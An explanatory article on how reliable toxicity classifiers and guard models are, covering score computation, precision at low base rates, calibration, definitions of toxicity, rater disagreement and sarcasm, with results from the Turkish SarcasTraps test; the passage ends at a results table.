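# How reliable toxicity classifiers are on sarcasm, dark humour, insults and adversarially framed text

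## What a toxicity classifier does and what its score means

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text, usually from 0 to 1, for abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful language. News sites, forums and game platforms run these classifiers on user comments, which arrive faster than staff can read them. Chatbot companies run a related kind, called a guard model, on users' prompts and the chatbot's answers. The system flags any text that scores at or above a set threshold, and a moderator or a fixed rule then determines whether to warn the author, hold the text for review or remove it.

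The arrangement works best when the words of a text carry its meaning, and often they do not. Consider three invented posts:

- "Oh wonderful, another family of them on our street. Just what we needed."
- "Best diet I ever tried, chemo. Down ten kilos and one breast."
- "Happy birthday, you ugly old bastard. First round's on me."

The sarcastic post contains no rude words. Its hostility comes from the ironic "wonderful" and the unexplained "them", so a classifier that relies on vocabulary will score it low. The birthday greeting is affectionate, but its strongest words are insults, so the same classifier will score it too high. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, a post by the company behind the open-source classifier Detoxify, warns that a comment containing swearing or insults will probably score as toxic regardless of the author's tone, even if it is humorous or self-deprecating.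 The post's example is "I am tired of writing this stupid essay", for which Detoxify's makers report a toxicity score of 99.7% in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*.

The chemotherapy joke is harder to score than either. A patient who makes it is using gallows humour at nobody else's expense, but someone who posts the same words under a photograph of a stranger's scar is being cruel. A classifier that receives only the text must give both comments the same score. More training on isolated comments cannot fix that, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

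### Four kinds of system

Detoxify is an encoder classifier. An encoder is a neural network that condenses a text into a list of numbers, and a thin layer on top converts that list into one score per label, such as "toxic" or "severe toxic". Unitary offers three versions, built on the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. Each was trained on data from a different public competition run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Encoder classifiers are small and need little computing power, and developers still build new ones. *Opir* (2026) describes GLiGuard, a safety classifier with 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while guard models typically have billions.

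Scoring services host a classifier online. Customers send text and get scores back, without direct access to the model. Jigsaw's Perspective API was the best-known such service for a decade. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint returns scores in 13 categories, including harassment, hate, violence and instructions for self-harm.

Guard models are language models that developers have tuned to judge conversations. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023), built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, takes a prompt or a response together with a list of hazard categories and generates a verdict as text. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Its prompt includes one safety principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and the model answers Yes or No to whether the text violates it. WildGuard, built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, detects malicious prompts and unsafe responses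 and evaluates refusals, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).

The remaining option is to give a general language model a written policy and ask whether a text violates it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including both specialised guard models and general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In content moderation, the best systems in each group detected 93% to 96% of harmful texts at similarly low false-positive rates, and the specialised systems ran about five times faster at the median. The test prompts were all unambiguously harmful or benign, so these figures don't measure performance on harder, borderline content, which would include all three posts above.

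Guard models and general models are growing more alike. *Shieldstral* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter guard model from Mistral, takes its policy as a plain-language question at the time of use. So does CoPE-B-S1, which Zentropi announced in October in *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026). Most guard models are less flexible. A comparison in *TRACE* (2026) lists NemotronGuard, GPTSafeGuard and YuFeng-XGuard as supporting user-defined categories, and Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma as not supporting them.

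### From text to action

All of these systems depend on human judgements at some stage. For the Jigsaw competitions, annotators rated over a million comments from Wikipedia and a commenting service called Civil Comments, choosing between descriptions such as "toxic" and "very toxic". Some comments went to ten annotators and some to thousands. ShieldGemma's developers used three raters per text and took the majority vote, so a text gets the same label whether all three raters agreed or they split two to one. Such splits depend on who is rating. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

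Training then adjusts the model until its scores sit close to the labels. The usual measure of closeness is cross-entropy. For a text with label $y$ (1 for toxic, 0 for not) and score $s$, the penalty is

$$-\left[\,y\log s+(1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right]$$

If the model cannot distinguish between the training texts in a certain group, it must give them all the same score $s$. If raters called a share $q$ of the group toxic, the average penalty is lowest exactly when $s=q$. A score therefore estimates how often raters objected to training texts that the model treats as similar to the one being scored. This accounts for the birthday greeting's score, since most comments that contain "you ugly old bastard" are presumably meant as insults.

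Providers explain their scores differently. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, described the early toxicity score as a measure of how similar a comment was to ones people had called toxic. According to later documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, a score of 0.8 meant that eight in ten readers would perceive the comment as toxic. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes its score as the model's confidence that a text contains content in a category. None of these scores measures severity, so a mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than an ambiguous threat.

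Platforms act on toxicity scores in very different ways. The commenting platform in Coral's *Toxic Comments* set a default threshold of 0.8 on Perspective's score. Commenters who exceeded it saw a warning and could rewrite the comment. If the second version still scored too high, it went to a moderator, who saw the score and decided. According to Jigsaw (2021), the New York Times used scores to decide which comments its moderators should read first and to approve those most likely to pass, while the gaming platform FACEIT issued warnings or bans based on the score, with a human moderator for appeals. A false alarm could therefore lose a FACEIT player their account, whereas a commenter on Coral's platform would be briefly annoyed or have to wait for a moderator.

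OpenAI advises customers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks. Its guide gives the example of a still from a war film, which the endpoint flags with a violence score of 0.86. The flag is correct by OpenAI's definition, since the category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, but the score doesn't determine whether the still should be removed.

### Where a guard model's number comes from

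A guard model generates words, so its score takes an extra step. At each position a language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. To get a score, the operator looks at the position where the verdict belongs, keeps only the two label tokens and rescales their probabilities so that those two sum to 1:

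$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Here $z$ is the logit of each label. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.20, and spreads the other 0.20 over the rest of its vocabulary. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

Shieldstral applies this formula to "yes" and "no" and flags at 0.5. ShieldGemma adds two adjustable constants:

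$$s=\frac{e^{\mathrm{LL}(\text{Yes})/T}+\alpha}{e^{\mathrm{LL}(\text{Yes})/T}+e^{\mathrm{LL}(\text{No})/T}+2\alpha}$$

LL is the log-likelihood of the token. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the settings behind ShieldGemma's published results, the formula reduces to the simple one. Raising either constant pulls every score towards 0.5. In the example above, $\alpha=0.1$ changes the score from 0.75 to 0.70, and $T=2$ changes it to about 0.63. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes using the probability of the first token as the "unsafe" score, which would give 0.60 in the example. A well-tuned guard model puts nearly all its probability on its two labels, and then the methods agree. Still, anyone who copies a threshold from one setup to another should check which formula each setup uses.

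Some software discards the score and returns only a verdict, and a user who has only the verdict cannot adjust the threshold. ShieldGemma's developers list WildGuard among the tools that give only a binary verdict, and Mozilla.ai's documentation for Llama Guard in its guardrail library says the library returns no score. When a model's weights are public, anyone who runs it can get the token probabilities, so the score is missing only because the software leaves it out.

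The wording of the request also affects the score. Shieldstral's developers trained it with instructions at three levels of strictness, from strict ones to flag borderline cases to lenient ones to flag only clear harm. The same text can therefore get a different score if the question or the instruction changes.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

The standard measures of a classifier all come from one table of counts. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, of which 200 are truly harmful, and the classifier at its chosen threshold produces this:

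| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Recall, sometimes called the detection rate, is the share of harmful texts that the system flags (160 / 200, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags (490 / 9,800, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful (160 / 650, or about 25%). The base rate is the share of texts in the stream that are harmful (here 2%).

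Three flags in four are mistakes, then, in a system that catches 80% of harm and wrongly flags only one harmless comment in twenty. The low base rate does this. Harmless comments outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1, and 5% of a very large group is still a large group. Test sets usually look nothing like such a stream. The prompt set of Waibl and colleagues holds 1,100 harmful texts and 300 benign ones, a base rate of 79%, and on that mix the same classifier would raise 880 correct flags and 15 false ones, for a precision of 98%. (Waibl and colleagues report detection and false-positive rates, which do not depend on the mix.)

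Many papers prefer a single figure, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. The classifier in the table has an F1 of 0.38 on the site's comments and would have 0.88 on the benchmark mix, with the same model and threshold. Shieldstral's headline average of 84.9% on text-safety benchmarks is an F1 score, so it does not carry over to a stream where harm is rare.

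Two further measures cover all thresholds at once. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes, and it varies with the base rate. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports it per category, ranging from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment, with 0.832 for harassment and 0.790 for hate. The area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, does not depend on the base rate. It equals the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

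### Calibration

Both area measures depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score, which turns 0.8 into 0.64, changes neither. A score of 0.8 can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the texts it scores 0.8 belong to the flagged class, and likewise at every other score.

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort $N$ texts into $M$ bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of texts there that are truly harmful, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

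$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share harmful}(B_m)-\text{mean score}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

An invented example with 1,000 texts and three bins:

| Score range | Texts | Mean score | Share harmful | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 700 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.060 |

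The ECE is 0.115. This classifier is overconfident at both ends of the scale, because texts it scores near 0 are harmful more often than the scores imply, and texts it scores near 1 are harmful less often. The ECE can also be low when a bin with few texts has a large gap. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts had landed in the top bin, its gap of 0.30 would have added only 0.003 to the ECE, even though most flags come from that bin.

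Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. They used the same calculation, except that they compared the model's confidence in whichever label it chose with its accuracy. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Several models made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. Calibration error also varied widely between datasets, and WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. The researchers excluded commercial scoring services because outsiders can't interpret their scores simply as probabilities.

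The nine models date from 2023 and 2024. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes the score of that newer model as calibrated, and Zentropi says the same of CoPE-B-S1's decisions. A high F1 does not show that either is calibrated, because squaring every score and the threshold would change the calibration but leave F1 the same. A buyer would need calibration figures measured on texts like their own.

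Perspective shows how far a score can sit from the probability that it resembles. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real comment section is. Suppose a score $s$ were perfectly calibrated on that balanced set. On a stream with base rate $\pi$, and with toxic and harmless comments otherwise like those in the set, the true probability $p$ would follow from

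$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

At a base rate of 2%, a score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 × 0.0204, or a probability of about 7.5%.

### Perspective API and the systems that remain

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, after work with the Wikimedia Foundation on abusive comments. It defined a toxic comment, roughly, as one rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The service was free, returned results in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. By February 2021 it processed 500 million requests a day, and its partners included publishers such as the New York Times and Le Monde.

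Researchers adopted Perspective just as readily. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, 18 of which are critiques. Of the other 223, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, 50 used it to measure online discourse, 29 used it to filter training text for language models and 61 used it to evaluate language models. The 140 papers in the last three groups relied on its scores as measurements, so its errors on jokes, insults and sarcasm carried over into their findings. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

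Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets Perspective's closure for 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the tool because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It stopped taking usage requests after February and offers no help with migration. Staff at Discourse, whose forum software had a Perspective plugin, have told users to move to something else. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets so that later work has a fixed set of scores for comparison.

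Several older alternatives are still available in late 2026. OpenAI's developer sheet from June still describes the moderation model of September 2024, and the company warns that customers may need to recalibrate policies built on its scores after an upgrade. Unitary's *Detoxify endpoints* offers Detoxify as a hosted service, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page lists Llama Guard 4, the 2025 successor to the original Llama Guard. New papers still use ShieldGemma and WildGuard, both from 2024, as points of comparison, alongside the newer Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025), which gives graded risk levels as well as categories, and this year's Shieldstral and CoPE-B-S1. Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier has both a fixed version that researchers can cite and a clear statement of what it measures and where that measurement stops applying. They think guard models with a written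 policy come closer to defining what they measure, but the definition comes from whoever writes the prompt, and few people keep a record of their prompts.

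## Toxicity, offence, hate speech and harm are different things

Raters produce the labels behind a score, and their answers depend on the question. Researchers have put many different questions to them. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Redefining Toxicity*, complain that the field attaches "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" to effectively the same data. The four ideas in this section's title can be defined separately:

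- Toxicity is a property of a comment in a discussion. In Jigsaw's definition, which many researchers and companies have adopted, a toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make people leave a discussion".
- Offence is a reaction. A reader feels insulted or disgusted, and another reader of the same words may not.
- Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, sex or disability. It can be perfectly polite.
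- Harm is damage to somebody, such as fear, lasting distress, exclusion or injury.

Usage is looser than this. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, treat "offensive" and "toxic" as synonyms because they find no widely accepted line between them. Four invented comments show why the distinctions are still worth keeping:

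- "This article is lazy, stupid rubbish. Do your job."
- "With the greatest respect to the ladies here, women lack the temperament to be judges."
- "Holy shit, that solo was fucking perfect."
- "I know what time your daughter leaves school. I'd delete that post."

| Comment | Toxic (Jigsaw) | Offensive | Hate speech | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude about an article | Yes, if it would drive people away | Probably to the writer | No | Little, from one comment |
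| Polite about women | Debatable | To many readers | Yes | Possibly, if repeated |
| Obscene compliment | No | Only to people who dislike swearing | No | No |
| Calm threat | Yes | Frightening more than offensive | No | Yes |

The cell is debatable because raters can take "disrespectful" to refer to a comment's tone or to its content. They will pass the comment about women judges only if they take the word to refer to tone.

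A definition based on vocabulary does worse, because it covers the rude comment and the compliment but misses the other two, which are the most likely to hurt someone. Berezin and colleagues make the same point with "Women, back to the kitchen!", which contains no derogatory word. Perspective's errors tended to follow this pattern. The appendix to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* categorises comments that Perspective and the survey's participants rated differently. Of the comments that Perspective scored high but participants saw little wrong with, 82% were classed as profanity ("Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff"). Of those that Perspective scored low but participants objected to, 39% were identity attacks, 17% were political and 9% were threats, including one about piping car exhaust into an unventilated room. These percentages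 cover only the comments on which the ratings differed, so they show which way Perspective erred but not how often.

Jigsaw also offered separate scores for narrower attributes. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google and Jigsaw, defines them. An identity attack is a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity, which comes close to hate speech. Profanity is swearing or other obscene language, and a threat is an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence. In principle, the obscene compliment should therefore score high for profanity and low for toxicity. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never explained how the attributes relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete, and that later research mostly used only the toxicity score.

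### "And" or "or"

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues report that the annotation scheme treated these criteria as alternatives, so a rater could label a comment toxic if it met only one. Goyal and colleagues used the same template but give the definition as requiring both. Both groups cite the same published instructions but interpret them differently, and some raters may also have been unsure how to read them.

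The difference matters a great deal for the labels. Suppose that of 1,000 comments 100 are rude, 60 would make people leave, and 40 are both. Under the joint reading 40 comments are toxic. Under the alternative reading the number is

$$100+60-40=120$$

Two-thirds of those 120 do not meet the public definition. Sixty are rude but would drive nobody away, and 20 would drive people away without being rude. The wider reading makes the calm threat easier to label, because a rater can mark it toxic without first deciding whether it is impolite. It makes the obscene compliment easier to mislabel, because a rater who thinks swearing is rude can mark it toxic without considering whether it would drive anyone away. A model trained on such labels learns the chance that raters saw at least one of the two qualities, while its users read the score as the chance of both. If half the raters follow one reading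 and half the other, the two groups will disagree on 80 of the 1,000 comments even if they share the same values.

Under either reading, raters have to guess who would leave. Rudeness is the obvious basis for that guess, so the second part of the definition may add little even where raters try to apply it. The premise that toxic comments drive people away is also questionable. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, and an earlier finding that toxic conversations on Twitter have larger and deeper reply trees. Time on a feed is not the same as staying in a particular discussion, so the experiment doesn't refute Jigsaw's definition. It does suggest that a quarrel can repel some readers and hold others, in which case whether a comment is "likely to make people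 leave" depends on the reader as well as the comment.

### A test on congressional tweets

Political scientists study incivility, which overlaps with toxicity but is not the same thing. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores on tweets by members of the US Congress with human coding of political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that the highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. If precision and recall were equal at that threshold, Perspective flagged a third of the uncivil tweets, and two thirds of its flags were wrong.

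How bad this is depends on how common incivility was in the sample. A threshold of zero flags every tweet, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $\pi$, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

If no threshold scored above 0.33, including a threshold of zero, which flags everything, then the base rate $\pi$ was at most about 20%. At a base rate near 20%, Perspective's best setting was hardly better than flagging everything. At 2%, flagging everything would score only 0.04, so 0.33 would reflect a real but weak signal. A different threshold would not have made the measurement usable in either case.

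Part of the shortfall comes from the definition of toxicity rather than the model. *Detecting Multidimensional Political Incivility on Social Media* (Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues, 2023) divides political incivility into impoliteness, which concerns manner, and intolerance, which concerns hostility to other people's place in political life, and presents a set of 13,000 political tweets built around that division. If a politician writes "My opponent's voters have no business choosing our laws", the sentence is intolerant but contains no rude words, a case Jigsaw's definition was not written for.

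A flawless toxicity classifier would therefore still score poorly on a test of incivility. Suppose coders marked 100 tweets as uncivil, 100 tweets were toxic by Jigsaw's definition, and 50 were both. A classifier that found exactly the toxic tweets would have a precision and recall of 50% against the incivility codes, and an F1 of 0.5. Perspective's mistakes would lower the F1 further. A single F1 cannot separate the effect of those mistakes from the effect of the differing definitions. Coders would have to label the same tweets under both definitions to do that.

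Some published findings use a toxicity score to measure a different concept. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, applied a classifier to all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009 and found that incivility rose 23% over a decade. Hartmann and colleagues list the paper among those that used Perspective's toxicity score in this way without acknowledging the difference. The trend could still be right, since a crude measure can track a change if its errors stay constant. But if members only began to swear more, the score would rise whether or not they became less tolerant. Motte, in *Insult Politics*, used both Perspective and a second measure from a language model for congressional tweets from 2017 to 2022.

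### Why raters disagree

Even when raters use the same definition, they disagree, and some of the disagreement is related to their identity. Goyal and colleagues recruited three groups of American raters, who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither (the control group). Five raters from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments. On a four-point toxicity scale, the control group's average differed by at least a full point from the African American group's on 12.4% of comments and from the LGBTQ group's on 12.5%. The figure was 8.5% for insults, about 6% for identity attacks, and under 1% for threats and profanity.

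People seem to disagree less when the question is narrower, but some of this contrast comes from the study's design. The narrower attributes had three-point scales, which leave less room for a full-point gap, and groups will easily agree about threats if few comments contain one. With five raters per group, chance would also produce some large gaps.

The gaps ran in both directions, so neither group was simply more sensitive. A control rater's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times an LGBTQ rater's, and did not differ significantly from an African American rater's. The averages were close even though the groups disagreed over particular comments. Of the comments with large gaps, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with no gap.

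Annotators' beliefs, as well as their identity, affect how they label text. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that more conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A company that hired mostly such annotators would get a classifier that is lenient on racism and strict on Black users' ordinary speech, even if nobody chose that policy. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that judgements varied with annotators' gender, age and politics, and that annotators called more texts toxic when they saw the context.

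Then there are texts that would divide almost any panel, jokes among them. Pachinger and colleagues had master's students relabel 1,983 comments from Jigsaw's first competition, most of them with five annotators each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. Alpha was 0.57 for whether a comment was toxic, below the customary minimum of 0.667 but in line with similar datasets. For which words were vulgar it was 0.05. The researchers had left out the most severe comments on purpose, so agreement over an ordinary stream could well be higher.

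They also read 60 comments on which annotators had split three to two in favour of "toxic". In 41, it was a matter of opinion whether the comment was an insult. In 12, the target was not a person, as when a Wikipedia editor called someone's edits "ridiculous" and readers had to decide whether that insulted the author. Five contained toxic language inside a quotation. Six were definite insults and four were definitely not toxic, so a few annotators had just made mistakes.

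### Keeping the disagreement

A majority vote turns all this into a single label. Suppose a comment demeans a group that makes up one in five readers, and everyone in that group objects to it but nobody else does. A random panel of five has about a 6% chance of including the three or more group members needed for a majority, so about 94% of the time the comment enters the training data labelled as harmless.

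The simplest remedy is to train on the share of raters who call a comment toxic. If seven in ten do, the label $y$ in the cross-entropy formula becomes 0.7 instead of 1. Jigsaw released individual judgements from almost 9,000 raters with this use in mind, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. A platform can also keep a yes-or-no label but change the rule for combining votes. Pachinger and colleagues gave more weight to minority votes for "toxic" and found that models learned from those labels effectively and missed fewer toxic comments.

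The share of raters who objected to a comment does not show which groups they belonged to. A score of 0.2 could mean that one group objects unanimously or that one person in five objects in every group. To preserve this difference, Goyal and colleagues trained a separate model on each group's ratings. They then tested how well each model ranked harmless comments containing an identity word below toxic comments without it. Compared with the control model, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' ratings did better for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim" and slightly better for "gay". The model trained on African American raters' ratings did better for "muslim" and worse for "gay" and "queer". Choosing raters from one affected group therefore does not ensure protection for the others.

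Berezin and colleagues want to judge toxicity by the audience's reaction instead of raters' opinions. They define toxicity as causing stress by breaking the norms of the setting, and estimate it from the share of replies to a post that are negative. If 12 of 20 replies are negative, the post scores 0.6. This method adapts to local slang, which is why they tested it on a Reddit community where African American English is welcome. But a racist post in a racist forum would collect approving replies and score near zero, and a post can't be scored until people have read it and replied. Annotators can also still disagree, because someone must judge which replies are negative. After the researchers kept only the four most reliable of their 11 annotators, any two agreed 67.8% of the time.

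Hartmann and colleagues make the broadest case for preserving the range of people's judgements. They argue that a score should reflect how much people agree, so that disagreement about a comment is visible, and that developers should document systematic differences between groups instead of averaging them away.

The objections are mostly practical. Five raters are too few to measure how divided opinion is. If opinion is evenly split, the share of votes from a panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and getting within 10 points of the true share 95% of the time takes about 96 raters per comment. Splits can also come from carelessness, as some did in Pachinger and colleagues' data, and a model trained to predict splits will predict carelessness too. Linking votes to identity requires the developer to hold personal data about annotators, a drawback that Hartmann and colleagues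 acknowledge.

### A platform still needs one rule

Even with a good estimate of the spread of opinion, a platform must either show a comment or hide it, and the comment's author is entitled to know which rule it broke. An estimate that 40 per cent of similar people would object doesn't give the author a rule to follow. This is the argument for prescriptive annotation, in which the developer writes a policy and raters apply it regardless of their own views. Descriptive annotation asks raters for those views instead. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, relabelled two datasets of offensive language under prescriptive guidelines and got higher agreement between human and language-model annotators than the original datasets had under descriptive guidelines.

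Higher agreement shows that the guidelines are clear, but they can still be wrong. Raters told to flag every swear word would agree almost perfectly, yet they would flag obscene compliments but not calm threats. Descriptive ratings are useful when choosing the rule because they identify who would object to each version. Once a platform has decided, for instance, that polite claims that women are unfit for office break its rules, it needs raters to apply that decision consistently, whether or not the claims bother them personally.

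## Sarcasm and irony

A platform that bans demeaning claims about a group has to know what each comment claims, but readers have to infer what a sarcastic comment claims. For example, the invented post "Oh wonderful, another family of them on our street" states approval but means the reverse. Anyone who applies the rule to the post's literal meaning will let it through.

### What counts as sarcasm

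Irony is a mismatch between what someone says and what they mean, or between what people expect and what happens. Sarcasm is the first kind of irony, usually used to criticise or mock. Satire is a genre of sketches, articles and posts that ridicule people or institutions, often through irony or exaggeration.

Scholars disagree about whether sarcasm is a type of irony or separate from it, and *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) cites work on both sides. The paper studies Turkish, which has no exact equivalent of the word "sarcasm", and Turkish datasets use the labels irony, satire and sarcasm for overlapping material.

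Researchers also disagree about how far the intended meaning must depart from the literal one. *Sarc7* (2025) defines sarcasm as remarks that convey the opposite of their literal meaning. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) defines irony more loosely, so that the two meanings may only be incongruent. Metin and Keküllüoğlu's annotators accepted any entry whose intended meaning differed from, reversed or distorted its surface meaning, including feigned ignorance and absurd exaggeration. In one thread in their data, about whether Freemasons or Jews control the world, a user replied that minibus and taxi drivers do. The reply is plainly not sincere, but the writer isn't claiming the opposite, so a test set built on the strict definition would leave it out.

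Sarcasm labels can come from readers, from the people who wrote the posts, or from tags. Reddit users often end a sarcastic comment with "/s", which gives researchers millions of free labelled examples. These are probably biased towards comments whose writers expected people to miss the joke. On one such set, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Don’t you get it?!* (2026), a panel of five people recognised sarcasm with 83% accuracy. An untuned version of the model behind ChatGPT reached about 70%, and a Llama model tuned for the task matched the panel.

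Most sarcasm breaks no rule, so recognising it is only part of a moderator's problem. Sarcasm is especially awkward for toxicity classifiers because people use it to complain or criticise while appearing less rude or unfair, according to earlier research cited by Metin and Keküllüoğlu. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity lists rudeness first, so sarcasm is partly a way of being hostile without meeting the definition.

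### Hateful or not, sarcastic or not

Metin and Keküllüoğlu labelled every text twice, once for hate and once for sarcasm, which gives four combinations. These examples are from their translations:

| | Not sarcastic | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | On Turkish and Greek soldiers swearing at each other: "Trash talk like this is better than actually fighting." | On whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world: "Minibus drivers and taxi drivers rule the world." |
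| Hateful | On Afghans and Pakistanis: they are "predatory, dishonorable" and must leave the country | On an "invasion" of a beach by Syrians: they are tired from the war, so "shouldn't they enjoy the beach a little bit?" |

The two sarcastic entries can lead to opposite errors. The beach comment is sympathetic if taken literally, but the writer presumably means that people fit enough to go swimming have no business claiming refuge. A classifier that relies on the wording will miss this contempt. The taxi comment attacks no group and, if anything, makes fun of the conspiracy theory in the thread's title, but a classifier that reacts to a mocking tone near the word "Jews" will flag it.

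A perfect sarcasm detector would not settle either case. In Metin and Keküllüoğlu's data 47% of the sarcastic entries are hateful, against 55% of the others, so knowing that an entry is sarcastic says very little about whether it is hateful. (Both shares are high because they went looking for hostile threads.)

### The SarcasTraps test

The 479 entries come from Ekşi Sözlük, a large Turkish discussion site where users post short entries under a shared title. Metin and Keküllüoğlu searched for titles about Greeks, Jews or Israelis, and immigrants or refugees, and picked those whose framing made hostility likely. They included a thread about an influx of Syrians, for example, but not one about Syrian cuisine. Where only part of a long entry was sarcastic or hateful, they kept only that part.

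Three native speakers, two of them the researchers, labelled the entries independently. For sarcastic entries, their instructions were to reconstruct the intended claim and judge that. They agreed more on whether an entry was hateful (Krippendorff's alpha 0.755) than on whether it was sarcastic (0.659). They discussed their disagreements and reached consensus on all but five entries, which they settled by majority vote. The final set has 124 entries that are neither hateful nor sarcastic, 107 that are only sarcastic, 154 that are only hateful and 94 that are both.

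They tested six systems. Four were classifiers made by training two encoders, the Turkish BERTurk and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, on each of two existing Turkish hate-speech datasets, SU-HS and Mayda. They trained each classifier five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The other two were the general language models GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, which received a definition of hate speech but no examples. All six received the thread's title along with the entry.

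Metin and Keküllüoğlu report precision and recall, and the false-positive rate follows from those and the size of each group:

$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{\text{recall}\times n_{\text{hateful}}}{n_{\text{harmless}}}\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}}-1\right)$$

On the sarcastic entries, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 0.819, or 77 of the 94 hateful ones. Its precision was 0.566, so those 77 were 56.6% of its flags. It must have raised 136 flags, of which 59 were wrong, and 59 of 107 harmless entries is 55%. The same calculation for every system gives this (the encoder figures are approximate because they start from averages):

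| System | Recall, plain | Recall, sarcastic | False positives, plain | False positives, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, SU-HS | 79% | 37% | 14% | 15% |
| BERTurk, Mayda | 82% | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, SU-HS | 68% | 29% | 10% | 9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Mayda | 66% | 32% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

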